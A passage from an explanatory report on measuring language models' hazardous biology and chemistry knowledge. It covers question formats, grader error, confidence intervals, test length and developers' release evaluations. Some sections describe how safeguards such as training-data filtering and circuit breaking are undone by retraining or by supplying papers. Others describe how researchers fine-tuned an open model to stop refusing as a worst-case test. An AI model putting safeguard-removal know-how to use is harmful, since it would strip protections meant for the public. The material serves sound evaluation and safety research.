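One chart in the paper labels the figures for separate answers as percentage points, but they must be percentages of the original score. The paper's other set of figures is smaller (23.1 for GPT-4o mini), and a loss from a score below 100% is always smaller in points than as a percentage of that score. Together, the two sets imply that GPT-4o mini's score fell from about 73% to 50%.

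GPT-4o mini could answer many of these questions one at a time, so a lack of knowledge can't explain the 23-point drop. Ivanov and Volkov suggest pairing questions to keep old benchmarks hard enough to separate strong models, but in a capability test, pairing could make a knowledgeable model look safe. Ivanov and Volkov expected reasoning models to do better but did not test any.

### Cloze scoring and the comparison of safeguards

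Cloze scoring gives the model a question without its answer options, then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the text of each option, so the model can't answer by elimination. O'Brien and colleagues used it as a second test of hazardous biology knowledge. They excluded 197 of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions because these make sense only when the options are shown, such as questions with "Both A and C" as an option. For the remaining 1,076, they compared the options' probabilities after correcting for length.

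Several open models scored much lower this way:

| Model | All questions, multiple choice | Robust questions, multiple choice | Cloze questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4% | 64.6% | 46.3% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 69.6% | 61.4% | 49.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.0% | 52.4% | 36.2% |
| O'Brien and colleagues' unfiltered model | 52.8% | 43.2% | 36.3% |

The models' ranking also changes with the question format. Llama was 3 points ahead of Tulu on the full multiple-choice test but 3.5 points behind on cloze. Gemma was 8 points ahead of the unfiltered model on multiple choice but level with it on cloze.

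O'Brien and colleagues then compared two ways of limiting a model's knowledge of hazardous biology: filtering the training data, and circuit breaking, which suppresses the knowledge after training. Circuit breaking trains small additions to the model so that harmless text produces the same internal signals as before, while hazardous text produces signals unrelated to the original ones. They also tried a version that disturbs the model's internal signals during this training to make the suppression harder to undo.

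A lower score on hazardous biology means a more effective safeguard. Circuit breaking lowered the score slightly more than filtering did on the robust multiple-choice questions, but filtering did slightly better on the cloze questions, bringing scores down to about the level of guessing. If a developer had run only one of these tests, their preferred safeguard would have depended on which test they chose. The two tests use different sets of questions (868 and 1,076), so the format may not be the only reason for the reversal.

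Another experiment suggests why the format matters. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract in each prompt. The filtered models did well, but the models with circuit breaking often failed even though the abstract contained the answer. Circuit breaking seems to interfere with how a model processes biological text, which would include the options of a multiple-choice question. Filtering removes facts but leaves the model able to read and compare options.

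The choice between safeguards also depends on the threat. Filtering gives little protection against a user who can supply the relevant papers. The filtered models held up better in both question formats against someone who retrains an open model on biology texts. Combining the two safeguards worked best against most attacks, but no model withstood being both retrained and given an abstract.

A low cloze score alone is weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) found that cloze scoring tends to suit tasks where the answer continues a text naturally, while lettered options suit tasks that require comparing them. It concludes that one fixed format often underestimates what models can do. Evaluators who compare safeguards should run both formats on the same questions and report both results.

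### Familiarity with the format

A model may score badly on a question format because its training included few examples of it. O'Brien and colleagues gave their unfiltered and weakly filtered models extra practice at ordinary multiple choice, which raised their scores by only about 2 points and left the gap between them almost unchanged. Tam and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on a less common format, questions with "None of the above" as an option, using the model's own right and wrong answers as examples.

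| Model and test | Before extra training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered model, robust WMDP biology questions | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| Weakly filtered model, same questions | 33.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, ordinary MMLU questions | 63.2% | 63.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, "None of the above" is right | 28.5% | 57.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, "None of the above" is wrong | 64.1% | 54.7% |

O'Brien and colleagues' two models had already been trained on millions of documents with instructions and answers, many of them multiple-choice questions, so a model without that training might gain more.

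Llama's score doubled on questions where "None of the above" was right, but its score on ordinary questions barely changed. The training had mostly made it more likely to choose that option, even when another answer was correct. Ivanov and Volkov saw a similar effect with paired questions. After training on pairs from WMDP's chemistry questions, GPT-4o mini lost 23.7% of its score on biology pairs instead of 31.6%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt made no significant difference.

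An unusual format can lower a model's score much more than ordinary multiple choice does, for reasons unrelated to hazardous knowledge. An evaluator who chooses one should also test the model on harmless questions in the same format. If the model does badly on those too, the format probably explains part of the low score.

### Open answers and their graders

In an open-answer test, the model sees only the question and writes its own answer. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) tested a way of marking such answers in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. In answer matching, a second language model receives the question, the reference answer and the written answer, and decides whether the two answers mean the same thing, so it doesn't have to solve the question itself.

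The first test used hard mathematics problems, because a program can check those answers exactly. Qwen2.5 7B answered the problems, and each method's score was its agreement with the program's marking of the model's written answers, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Matching to a reference answer, with a 1.7-billion-parameter model | 0.97 |
| Judging without a reference answer, with DeepSeek-V3 | 0.72 |
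| Showing each option separately and asking whether it is correct | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Cloze scoring | 0.07 |

In about 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the answer itself. The comparison uses written answers as the standard, so a format that tests recognition was bound to agree less well with it. That standard makes sense for judging what a model can tell a user who has no idea of the answer. But a user who already has several candidate answers could benefit from a model that only recognises the right one.

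Chandak and colleagues then hand-graded 800 answers from each of two harder tests, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond. Recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Removing the answer options from GPQA-Diamond lowered scores by over 20% and changed the ranking of the models, and the best model scored 60%.

Other studies also find that models score lower without answer options. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) found that models scored 12 to 39 points lower when they had to calculate an answer instead of choosing one. Wrong answer keys in the original test contributed to some of the larger gaps, and the weakest models may also have lost points because the new format required extra work.

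Options can also mislead a model that knows the answer. *LongAudioSpan* (2026), a test of understanding long recordings, gave five closed models the same questions with and without answer options. In 19% of cases, the model was right only with options, and in 6% only without them. On one question, all five models answered correctly in their own words, but four chose a more dramatic distractor when they saw the options. A multiple-choice score is therefore not a strict upper limit on what a model can do with open questions.

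Some multiple-choice questions don't work without their options. "Which of these liquids boils at the lowest temperature?" can't be answered without the list, and rewording it as "Which liquid boils at the lowest temperature?" makes the answer helium. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough to answer without options and had a single correct answer, which removed more than half. If the same share of WMDP's 408 chemistry questions were removed, fewer than 204 would remain. Rewriting can save some of the removed questions, but experts would need to check the new versions.

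**Errors by the grader.** Suppose a grader accepts a share s of the right answers and a share f of the wrong ones. If the model's true accuracy is a, its recorded score is

score = a × s + (1 − a) × f

With a true accuracy of 40%, a grader that accepts 98% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones gives a score of 45.2%. Someone who has estimated s and f from a hand-marked sample can work backwards:

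a = (score − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here, (0.452 − 0.10) ÷ (0.98 − 0.10) again gives 40%. With s = 1 and f = 1/4, the same formula corrects for guessing on four-option questions. A multiple-choice test is like a grader that accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, except that its error rate from blind guessing is known in advance.

Graders without a reference answer tend to be too generous. In Chandak and colleagues' study, over 80% of the errors by the strongest such judges were wrong answers that they accepted. The choice of grader and marking rule can also move a score a long way. *IndustrialKnowEval* had two graders mark the same open answers from ten models. On its first level, the average scores were:

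| Marking rule | Qwen-Plus as grader | GPT-6-sol as grader |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit | 48.2% | 52.0% |
| All or nothing | 21.9% | 35.6% |

Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could exploit the matcher, for example by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. They suggest reporting a multiple-choice score alongside the matched score, since a model that scores well only with the matcher deserves a closer look.

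### The case for keeping multiple choice

Multiple-choice tests are still easier to mark and repeat than open-answer tests. They also allow comparison with earlier models, whose published WMDP scores nearly all come from four-option questions. An evaluator who switches to open answers can't make that comparison without also running the older models on the new test.

Cost is a weaker reason to choose multiple choice than it used to be. Across 17 models, Chandak and colleagues found that open answers graded by matching them to a reference answer cost no more than written multiple-choice answers, because models wrote longer replies when they had options to check. Letter scoring is still cheaper than either.

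For most capability tests, it makes sense to keep the four-option questions and add open-ended versions of those that can be answered without seeing the options. An evaluator can then compare the two scores on the same questions. A low score in both formats is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low score in one, provided the model didn't refuse to answer.

The evaluator should also check which format the model receives. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) describes a program that splits a task among several calls to a model and leaves the answer options out of most of them, so a multiple-choice question becomes open-ended in those calls.

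| Purpose | Suitable format | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Compare a model with published scores | The original four-option questions | Use the same prompt and scoring rule for every model |
| Rule out hazardous knowledge | Four options and open answers on the same questions | Count refusals separately in both formats |
| Show that a model can recall facts unaided | Short open answers matched to a reference | Mark a sample by hand to measure the grader's errors |
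| Show that a model can reject wrong answers | "None of the above", right in some questions and wrong in others | Leave out questions that ask for the best option |
| Separate models that score near 100% | More options or select all | Use plausible distractors and check for order bias |
| Test a model before chat training | Lettered options and cloze scoring | State the length correction |
| Compare safeguards | Multiple choice, cloze and questions with a supplied text | Use the same questions in each format where possible |
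| Find out whether a model can produce a usable plan | Long open answers marked by experts | Agree on the marking rules before anyone reads the answers |

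## Deciding how many questions are enough

Any test contains only a few of the questions that someone could write on its subject. A model that gets 70% right on one set might get 65% or 75% on another set of the same length and difficulty. This variation is called sampling error, and a longer test has less of it.

### The interval around a score

A model's true score is the share it would get right over all questions of the same kind. A 95% confidence interval is a range of true scores that are compatible with the observed one. If many evaluators each drew their own questions and calculated an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score. The Wilson interval, which suits questions marked right or wrong, contains every true score t for which

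|p − t| ≤ 1.96 × √(t(1 − t) ÷ n)

where p is the observed score and n is the number of questions. The square root is the standard deviation of the score for a model whose true score is t.

| Questions | Right answers | 95% Wilson interval | Rules out a true score of 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35 (70%) | 56% to 81% | No |
| 200 | 140 (70%) | 63% to 76% | Yes |
| 408 | 286 (70%) | 65% to 74% | Yes |
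| 1,273 | 891 (70%) | 67% to 72% | Yes |

On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, the confidence interval extends about 2.5 percentage points either side of the score. Halving its width would take about four times as many questions.

Suppose a developer runs further tests on any model that might have a true score of 80% or more. The 50-question test can't clear this model, because 80% is inside the interval, but the 200-question test can. Solving the Wilson condition for n gives the shortest test that would be enough:

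n = 3.84 × t(1 − t) ÷ (p − t)²

If a model scores 70%, a test needs 62 questions to rule out a true score of 80% and 289 to rule out 75%. A planned test needs more, because a model with a true score of 70% will score above 70% about half the time. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a true score of 80% for such a model, the test needs about 137 questions.

Scores on small groups of questions within a test have very wide intervals. If a model correctly answers 12 of WMDP's 15 chemistry questions on avoiding detection, the interval for its score on that topic runs from 55% to 93%.

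The confidence interval covers only sampling error. If errors in the answer key lower a score by 5 points, a longer test with the same error rate gives a narrower interval around a score that is still 5 points too low.

### Why the usual formula fails on small tests

Most reports that give an interval use a simpler formula, the normal approximation:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The Wald formula for a 95% confidence interval estimates the spread from the observed score, which makes it inaccurate when that score is close to 0% or 100%. For 19 right answers out of 20, it gives 85% to 105%, while the Wilson interval is 76% to 99%. For 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, as if the model could never make a mistake, while the Wilson interval is 84% to 100%.

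Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often intervals based on the normal approximation miss the true score. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this approximation for large samples. They simulated 80,000 tests of 3 to 100 questions with known true scores. At 100 questions, the approximation's 95% intervals missed the true score 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. Intervals from bootstrapping, which recalculates the score on random redraws of the same questions, also did badly. Wilson intervals contained the true score close to 95% of the time, as did Bayesian intervals covering the middle 95% of a beta distribution with parameters (right answers + 1) and (wrong answers + 1).

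The simulated true scores were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so they included many extreme cases, where the approximation is least accurate. The approximation does little harm in the middle of the range. For 35 right answers out of 50, it gives an interval of 57% to 83%, compared with 56% to 81% for Wilson. The choice of formula hardly matters on a whole WMDP subset, but the Wilson interval is just as easy to compute and is safer for small groups of questions.

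### Questions that share a source

All these formulas assume that the questions are independent. If five questions come from the same paper, a model that knows the paper may get all five right, so the five may provide little more information than one.

Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ, which is 0 if questions from one source are no more alike than any others and 1 if the model always gets them all right or all wrong. With V questions from each source, the variance of the score grows by a factor called the design effect:

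design effect = 1 + (V − 1) × ρ

Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the number of independent questions the test is worth.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, had a small mathematics model answer 100 problems at a time from GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that a program makes by changing the names and numbers in templates. When the problems came from 100 templates, the model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across repeated draws. When they came from 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% confidence intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

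The correlation between problems from the same template was 0.74. With that correlation, 200 questions in groups of five have a design effect of 3.96 and provide about as much information as 50 independent questions, so the 200-question test above would no longer be enough to rule out 80%. Other tests are much less affected. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software projects, the typical correlation within a project was 0.034, so 200 tasks in groups of five would provide about as much information as 176 independent tasks.

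An evaluator can use clustered standard errors to estimate from the test results how questions that share a source affect a score's uncertainty. A standard error is the estimated standard deviation of a score, and an ordinary 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The calculation multiplies the deviations from the average score for every pair of questions from the same source, then adds the products to the variance. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, did this for Anthropic models on two reading tests. The standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 on DROP, but only from 0.46 to 0.51 on RACE-H.

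This method needs many sources. On Qiu's 10-template tests, a similar method that redrew whole templates gave 95% intervals that contained the true score 85% of the time. Estimating ρ from separate questions and widening the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect raised that to 93%. But ρ depends on the model as well as the test, so a value estimated on an older model is only a guide.

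When writing new questions, it's better to find more sources than to write more questions from each. When the correlation (ρ) between problems from the same template was 0.74, going from 5 to 10 problems per template reduced the standard deviation by only about 2%.

### Comparing two models question by question

Suppose Model A gets 265 of 408 chemistry questions right and Model B gets 245, a gap of 4.9 points. If the evaluator has only the two totals, the variance of the gap is the sum of the two scores' variances. The 95% interval is then −1.7 to 11.5 points, so Model B could be the better model.

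That calculation treats the two models as if they had taken different tests. In fact they answered the same questions, and a hard question tends to defeat both, so much of the luck in the choice of questions cancels out. Miller recommends using the difference on each question instead. Suppose both models are right on 215 questions, only A on 50, only B on 30, and neither on 113. If b and c are the numbers that only A and only B got right,

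standard error of the gap = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

This gives 2.2 points and an interval of 0.6 to 9.2, so the data now favour A. Bowyer and colleagues found that the paired normal approximation also gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests, and they recommend a Bayesian version.

The same reasoning shows how large the gap between two models must be for it to be statistically significant on a test 80% of the time. The table lists these gaps, assuming that the models score near 60–65% and that, as in the example, exactly one of them answers correctly on about 20% of questions.

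| Questions | Comparing question by question | Comparing totals only |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 17.5 points | 27.1 points |
| 200 | 8.8 points | 13.5 points |
| 408 | 6.1 points | 9.5 points |
| 1,273 | 3.5 points | 5.4 points |

Comparing the two models question by question improves precision here as much as making the test 2.4 times longer. It requires no further testing if the evaluator has kept both models' answers to every question.

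In a planning example, Miller calculates that detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions. The calculation uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models, but its stated assumptions give 1/12, which lowers the number to 727. Both figures assume that the evaluator scores each question by the probability the model gives the correct option. If the evaluator instead marks answers right or wrong, as in the table, detecting the same gap takes about 1,700 questions.

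### Meta's results for Code World Model

Meta tested Code World Model (CWM), a model for writing and reasoning about computer code, against three open models before releasing it. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* gives these WMDP scores with 95% intervals:

| Model | Biology (1,273 questions) | Chemistry (408 questions) | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 86.4% ± 1.8 | 76.5% ± 4.2 | 70.5% ± 2.0 |
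| gpt-oss-120b | 86.3% ± 1.9 | 73.3% ± 4.3 | 61.4% ± 2.1 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 83.2% ± 2.0 | 65.9% ± 4.6 | 69.0% ± 2.1 |
| CWM | 78.1% ± 2.3 | 64.6% ± 4.5 | 63.6% ± 2.2 |

The chemistry intervals are about twice as wide as the biology ones because the test has less than a third as many questions.

CWM has the lowest score in both biology and chemistry, but its gaps to all three other models are outside the margin of error only in biology. Based on total scores, its gap to Qwen3-Coder is 5.1 points in biology (interval 2.1 to 8.1) and 1.3 points in chemistry (−5.1 to 7.7). A question-by-question comparison would probably narrow the chemistry interval, though a gap of 1.3 points would be hard to confirm with 408 questions. In cybersecurity, Meta describes CWM as at or below the other models, although it scored 2.2 points above gpt-oss-120b, a gap within the margin of error (−0.8 to 5.2).

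To justify releasing CWM, Meta needs to show that it adds little to what people can already download. That depends on how CWM compares with the best available model, not on these close comparisons. Maverick is ahead of CWM by 5.7 to 18.1 points in chemistry and by more than 3 points in each of the other two subjects, so the WMDP data, at least, support Meta's claim.

### More questions or more runs

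When a model draws its answers at random, a score also varies between runs on the same questions. Miller splits the variance of a score into two parts:

variance = (variation between questions + average variation within a question ÷ K) ÷ n

where K is the number of times the model answers each question. More runs reduce only the second part, while more questions reduce both. If the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 over the questions, four runs instead of one make the interval 29% narrower, and no number of runs can make it more than 42% narrower.

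Running a test several times may narrow the interval only slightly, as one of Meta's biology tests shows. Meta ran CWM seven times on 100 questions about human pathogens and reported a score of 31.2% ± 7.8. A single run with that score would have an interval of about ± 9.1.

As an alternative to repeated runs, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model gives the correct option, which eliminates the variation within questions. Setting the temperature to zero makes the answers repeatable but may not narrow the confidence interval. In Miller's true/false example, it triples the variation between questions, which cancels the gain from removing the variation within them.

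High agreement between runs is weak evidence that a test is long enough. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) took 50 answers from Qwen3-8B to every question in six benchmarks and compared one half of them with the other. The correlation across questions was at least 0.846, so the model tended to get the same questions right and wrong each time, but it might still score quite differently on new questions.

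### Reliability and test length

Psychometricians, who study how well tests measure people, define reliability as a ratio:

reliability = variance of true scores ÷ (variance of true scores + error variance)

A reliability of 0.60 means that 60% of the variance in scores across a group of test-takers comes from real differences between them.

A common estimate is Cronbach's alpha, which needs the answers of a whole group of models to every question:

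alpha = n ÷ (n − 1) × (1 − sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) ÷ variance of the number right)

where pᵢ is the share of models that got question i right. Suppose that on a 20-question test the values of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) add up to 4.0 and the number of right answers has a variance of 9.3. Alpha is then 0.60. It tends to understate the true reliability slightly.

The Spearman–Brown formula predicts what happens if the test becomes k times as long:

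new reliability = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where r is the current reliability. It follows from the ratio above. Adding up k sets of equivalent questions multiplies the variance of true scores by k², because a strong model gains on every set, but it multiplies the error variance only by k, because independent errors partly cancel. Starting from 0.60 with 20 questions, the formula predicts 0.75 with 40, 0.86 with 80 and 0.90 with 120.

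In practice, reliability rises less with test length than the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. Lee (2026), in *How Reliable Are Psychological Measurements?*, calculated the reliability of 889 public datasets of test and questionnaire answers. Tests twice as long tended to have 21% to 23% less unreliability (1 minus reliability). For a test that starts with a reliability of 0.80, the formula predicts 44% less.

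| Questions | Spearman–Brown | Pattern in Lee's datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 0.68–0.69 |
| 80 | 0.86 | 0.75–0.76 |

Lee compared different tests rather than short and long versions of the same test, so the result doesn't refute the Spearman–Brown formula. The formula assumes that added questions are equivalent to the old ones, but longer tests cover more varied material, which probably explains the result. An evaluator who adds procurement questions to a chemistry test should expect a smaller gain in reliability than the formula predicts.

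A test's reliability depends on the group of models tested as well as on the test itself. Suppose a test's error has a standard deviation of 2 points. In a group of models whose true scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, its reliability is 100 ÷ (100 + 4), or 0.96. In a group of leading models whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 2 points, it is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or 0.50. A developer could therefore raise a test's reliability by adding very weak models to the group, even though the questions and the margin of error would stay the same.

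In 21 of Lee's datasets, the estimate was negative because the people tested differed too little for the test to tell them apart. Lee warns that scoring items in the wrong direction can also make the estimate negative, so it is worth checking the scoring before drawing conclusions about the test.

Reliability is useful for judging whether a test can rank a particular group of models. The confidence interval is the better guide for deciding whether one model crosses a fixed threshold, because it doesn't depend on which other models took the test.

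### When a shorter test is enough

Some questions tell an evaluator more than others. A question that nearly every model gets right does little to separate a strong model from a very strong one. Item response theory describes this by giving each model an ability, a, and each question a difficulty, b, on the same scale. For four-option questions with guessing fixed at 0.25,

P(right answer) = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

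A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly. On a question far too hard for it, its chance falls to 25% and no lower.

How much a question reveals about a model's ability is called its information:

information = (P − 0.25)² × (1 − P) ÷ (0.75² × P)

The standard error of the ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total information.

| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a right answer | Information |
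|---|---|---|
| −2 | 34% | 0.028 |
| −1 | 45% | 0.088 |
| 0 | 62.5% | 0.150 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.135 |
| 2 | 91% | 0.076 |
| 3 | 96% | 0.033 |

Fifty questions matched to the model's ability provide a total information of 7.5, which gives an ability estimate with a standard error of 0.37. Reaching the same precision with the easiest kind of question in the table would take about 224 questions. Hard questions are also uninformative because many correct answers to them are lucky guesses.

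More complex versions of the theory also give each question a slope, which measures how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) shows that a steeper slope makes a question more informative, especially when its difficulty is close to the model's ability. Estimating slopes requires answers from many models. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had only 12 models for 3,773 questions in *FUSE*, so they fixed every slope at 1.

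A shorter test can be enough if evaluators already know from earlier models' answers how hard each question is, and if the questions all test roughly the same ability. For instance, to check a model against a threshold of 80%, an evaluator would choose questions that a model at the threshold answers correctly about 60% to 80% of the time.

The raw percentage on such a selection can't replace the full score. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) chose the most informative questions from a multilingual version of MMLU. Accuracy on the chosen questions was about 8 points higher than on the full benchmark when the selection used slopes, and 6.5 points lower when it didn't. The evaluator should use the estimated ability to predict the model's score on the full test and compare that prediction with the threshold.

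Selecting questions by difficulty can also leave out a whole topic. If the shorter chemistry test has no questions on avoiding detection, it can't measure what a model knows about that topic.

### Reporting sampling error and other variation

A confidence interval for one run doesn't include the effect of changing the prompt, the order of the options or the scoring rule, and adding questions doesn't remove that effect. Meta tried six system prompts (standing instructions that precede the question) with CWM on four biology tests other than WMDP. Scores with the best and worst prompts differed by 3.5 to 5.1 points, depending on the test.

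For its biology and chemistry tests, Meta calculated intervals with a two-level bootstrap. The program draws questions at random with replacement, draws from the model's repeated answers to each one, and averages the results. It does this 1,000 times and multiplies the standard deviation of the averages by 1.96. Meta acknowledges that this combines the variation between questions with the variation between runs. Readers can't tell from the combined figure alone whether more questions or more runs would narrow the interval.

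A report is clearer when it lists each kind of variation on its own line. Suppose an evaluator runs the 408 chemistry questions with three reasonable prompts, each in the four cyclic orders that offset order bias, for 12 runs in all. The evaluator then calculates the confidence interval by resampling the questions at random, keeping all 12 answers to each question together. Treating the answers as 4,896 separate questions would make the interval far too narrow.

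| What varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Average over all 12 runs | 70.1% |
| Questions (95% interval) | 66.0% to 74.2% |
| Prompt, averaged over orders | 67.9%, 70.3%, 72.1% |
| Order, averaged over prompts | 69.1%, 69.9%, 70.4%, 71.0% |
| Letter scoring in place of written answers | 66.4% |

The evaluator can also repeat one of the runs without changing anything, to see how many answers flip by chance.

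Someone who needs a single margin of error for new questions and a new prompt can add the two variances. The three prompts have a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the sampling error is also about 2.1. The combined error is √(2.1² + 2.1²), or 3.0 points, which gives a margin of about ± 5.8 points. This margin is rough because three prompts are too few to estimate a standard deviation well and the evaluator picked them by hand, so the report should keep the separate lines.

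The separate lines can change a decision. With a threshold of 75%, an evaluator would clear this model based on the average score and its interval. But the model scored 72.1% with the best prompt, and the interval for that score reaches about 76%. An evaluator who wants to rule the capability out should use the best prompt, because a user could find it too, and by that standard 408 questions are too few.

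## Using the score in a decision to release a model

A developer deciding whether to release a model wants to know whether people could do more harm with the model than without it. A test score answers a smaller question, however narrow its confidence interval. Getting from the score to the decision takes four claims:

1. The model can answer questions about a hazardous subject.
2. It can give help that someone could use.
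3. The help makes a person better at the task. The size of the improvement is the uplift.
4. The improvement leads to harm.

Arguing that a model is dangerous requires all four claims to be true, so one false claim is enough to argue that it is safe. A developer could in principle stop testing early if the model really couldn't answer the questions. A high score supports the claim that the model can answer them but leaves the other three open.

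### What developers run now

OpenAI tested gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), before releasing it in 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, describe eight biology tests. These five show the range of formats:

| Test | Format | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple choice | 80%, the experts' most common answers |
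| Virology Capabilities Test | Select all, 101 questions without images | 22%, the average expert |
| ProtocolQA | Short open answers, marked by a model | 54%, the 80th percentile of experts |
| TroubleshootingBench | Short open answers on 52 unpublished laboratory protocols | The 80th percentile of 12 experts |
| Gryphon Free Response | Long open answers, marked by a model with a rubric | About 20% |

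The other three come from SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks. Two use select-all questions, and one uses open answers graded with a rubric.

The baselines measure different things. The 80% on the multiple-choice test is a consensus score, based on the answer that most experts chose for each question. A group's consensus usually beats its average member. Suppose five experts each get 60% of questions right, and their errors are independent and evenly spread over three distractors. Their most common answer would be right about 81% of the time, with ties broken at random. A model that scored 70% would beat every expert in the group but not their consensus.

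Wallace and colleagues also tried to find out what an attacker could turn gpt-oss into. They trained it to stop refusing, then trained it further on biology tasks with a web browser. The training material included WMDP's biology and chemistry questions, so WMDP could no longer test that version. They compared the retrained model with OpenAI's o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" risk level. On OpenAI's own four biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on the multiple-choice test and did worse on the other three. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on Gryphon Free Response because it refused the questions.

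Reflection AI's November 2026 report on Beam uses a similar mix for biology: three sets of select-all questions, one set of open answers, two computer-based design tasks, a refusal test and a small human trial. WMDP is the only benchmark with results in the report's chemical-weapons section. Reflection AI also cites an outside assessment and the practical obstacles to misuse, but the chemical rating still has much less published evidence than the biological one. Beam could write up to 65,536 tokens per reply on the biology tests, but it could not write out any reasoning on WMDP because Reflection AI used letter scoring.

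Anthropic sets its thresholds by what people could do with a model. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two. A model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on that model, partly because it still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2.

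Multiple-choice tests can contribute little to a judgement about CB-2. To test Claude Mythos 5.2, the next model in the series, Anthropic asked teams of experts to work on research problems with it for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 15 working days without the model, while the equivalent estimate for Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger thezvi quotes these results and agrees that the model falls short of CB-2, but wants Anthropic to say what higher number would have crossed the threshold. The same question applies to most current thresholds, because they are defined in words and the developer decides what counts as meeting them.

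| Developer and model | Questions with fixed options | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection AI, Beam | WMDP chemistry, three select-all biology tests | Comparison with other open models |
| Meta, Code World Model | WMDP, select-all tests, Meta's own private questions | Comparison with three open models |
| OpenAI, GPT-Rosalind 5.5 | Select-all virology questions | One part of a set with open answers and design tasks |
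| Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Virology Capabilities Test | Automated check for CB-1 |

OpenAI still used ProtocolQA to test GPT-Rosalind 5.5 but turned 108 of its multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* lists a version of the Virology Capabilities Test among Google's tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model. Google's report on that model fully or partly met at most 5 of the 19 applicable reporting criteria for any one test. OpenAI's report on o3 met 11 of 20 for its best-documented test.

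### The Virology Capabilities Test

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) consists of questions about how to fix problems in virology experiments. Each question offers four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct statement and no wrong one, so guessing seldom works. The current version has 279 questions, and 172 of them need an image.

| Model | Version of the test | Model's score | Expert baseline |
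|---|---|---|---|
| Code World Model | 101 questions without images | 23.8% | 22% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 101 questions without images | 40.7% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | With images | 48.3% | 22.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | With images | 57.4% | 22.1% |
| Beam | 107 questions without images | 52.0% | 21.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 107 questions without images | 56.4% | 21.1% |

The first two rows come from the *Code World Model Preparedness Report*, the two Claude scores from *Section 2*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, and the last two rows from Reflection AI. Scores from different versions aren't strictly comparable, but the best models now score far above the expert baseline on every version.

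All-or-nothing marking makes the gap look larger than marking each statement separately would. Suppose every question had six statements and each judgement were independent. An expert who scored 22% would judge about 78% of statements correctly, and a model that scored 57% would judge about 91% correctly. The model would still be better, but its score being more than twice the expert's would reflect the marking rule as much as the difference in knowledge.

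Small gaps between models mean little on this test. For a single run over 107 questions, Beam's score of 52% would have a 95% interval of about 43% to 61%. Beam is therefore clearly above the experts, but we can't tell whether it is better than GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which scored 50.5%. Reflection AI ran the test three times, which reduces the error from variation between runs but not the error from using only 107 questions.

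A score above the expert baseline doesn't show that a model can replace an expert. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks about written descriptions or pictures of an experiment that has already gone wrong. An expert in a laboratory also has to notice the problem, fix it and recognise whether the fix worked.

### From answering questions to giving usable help

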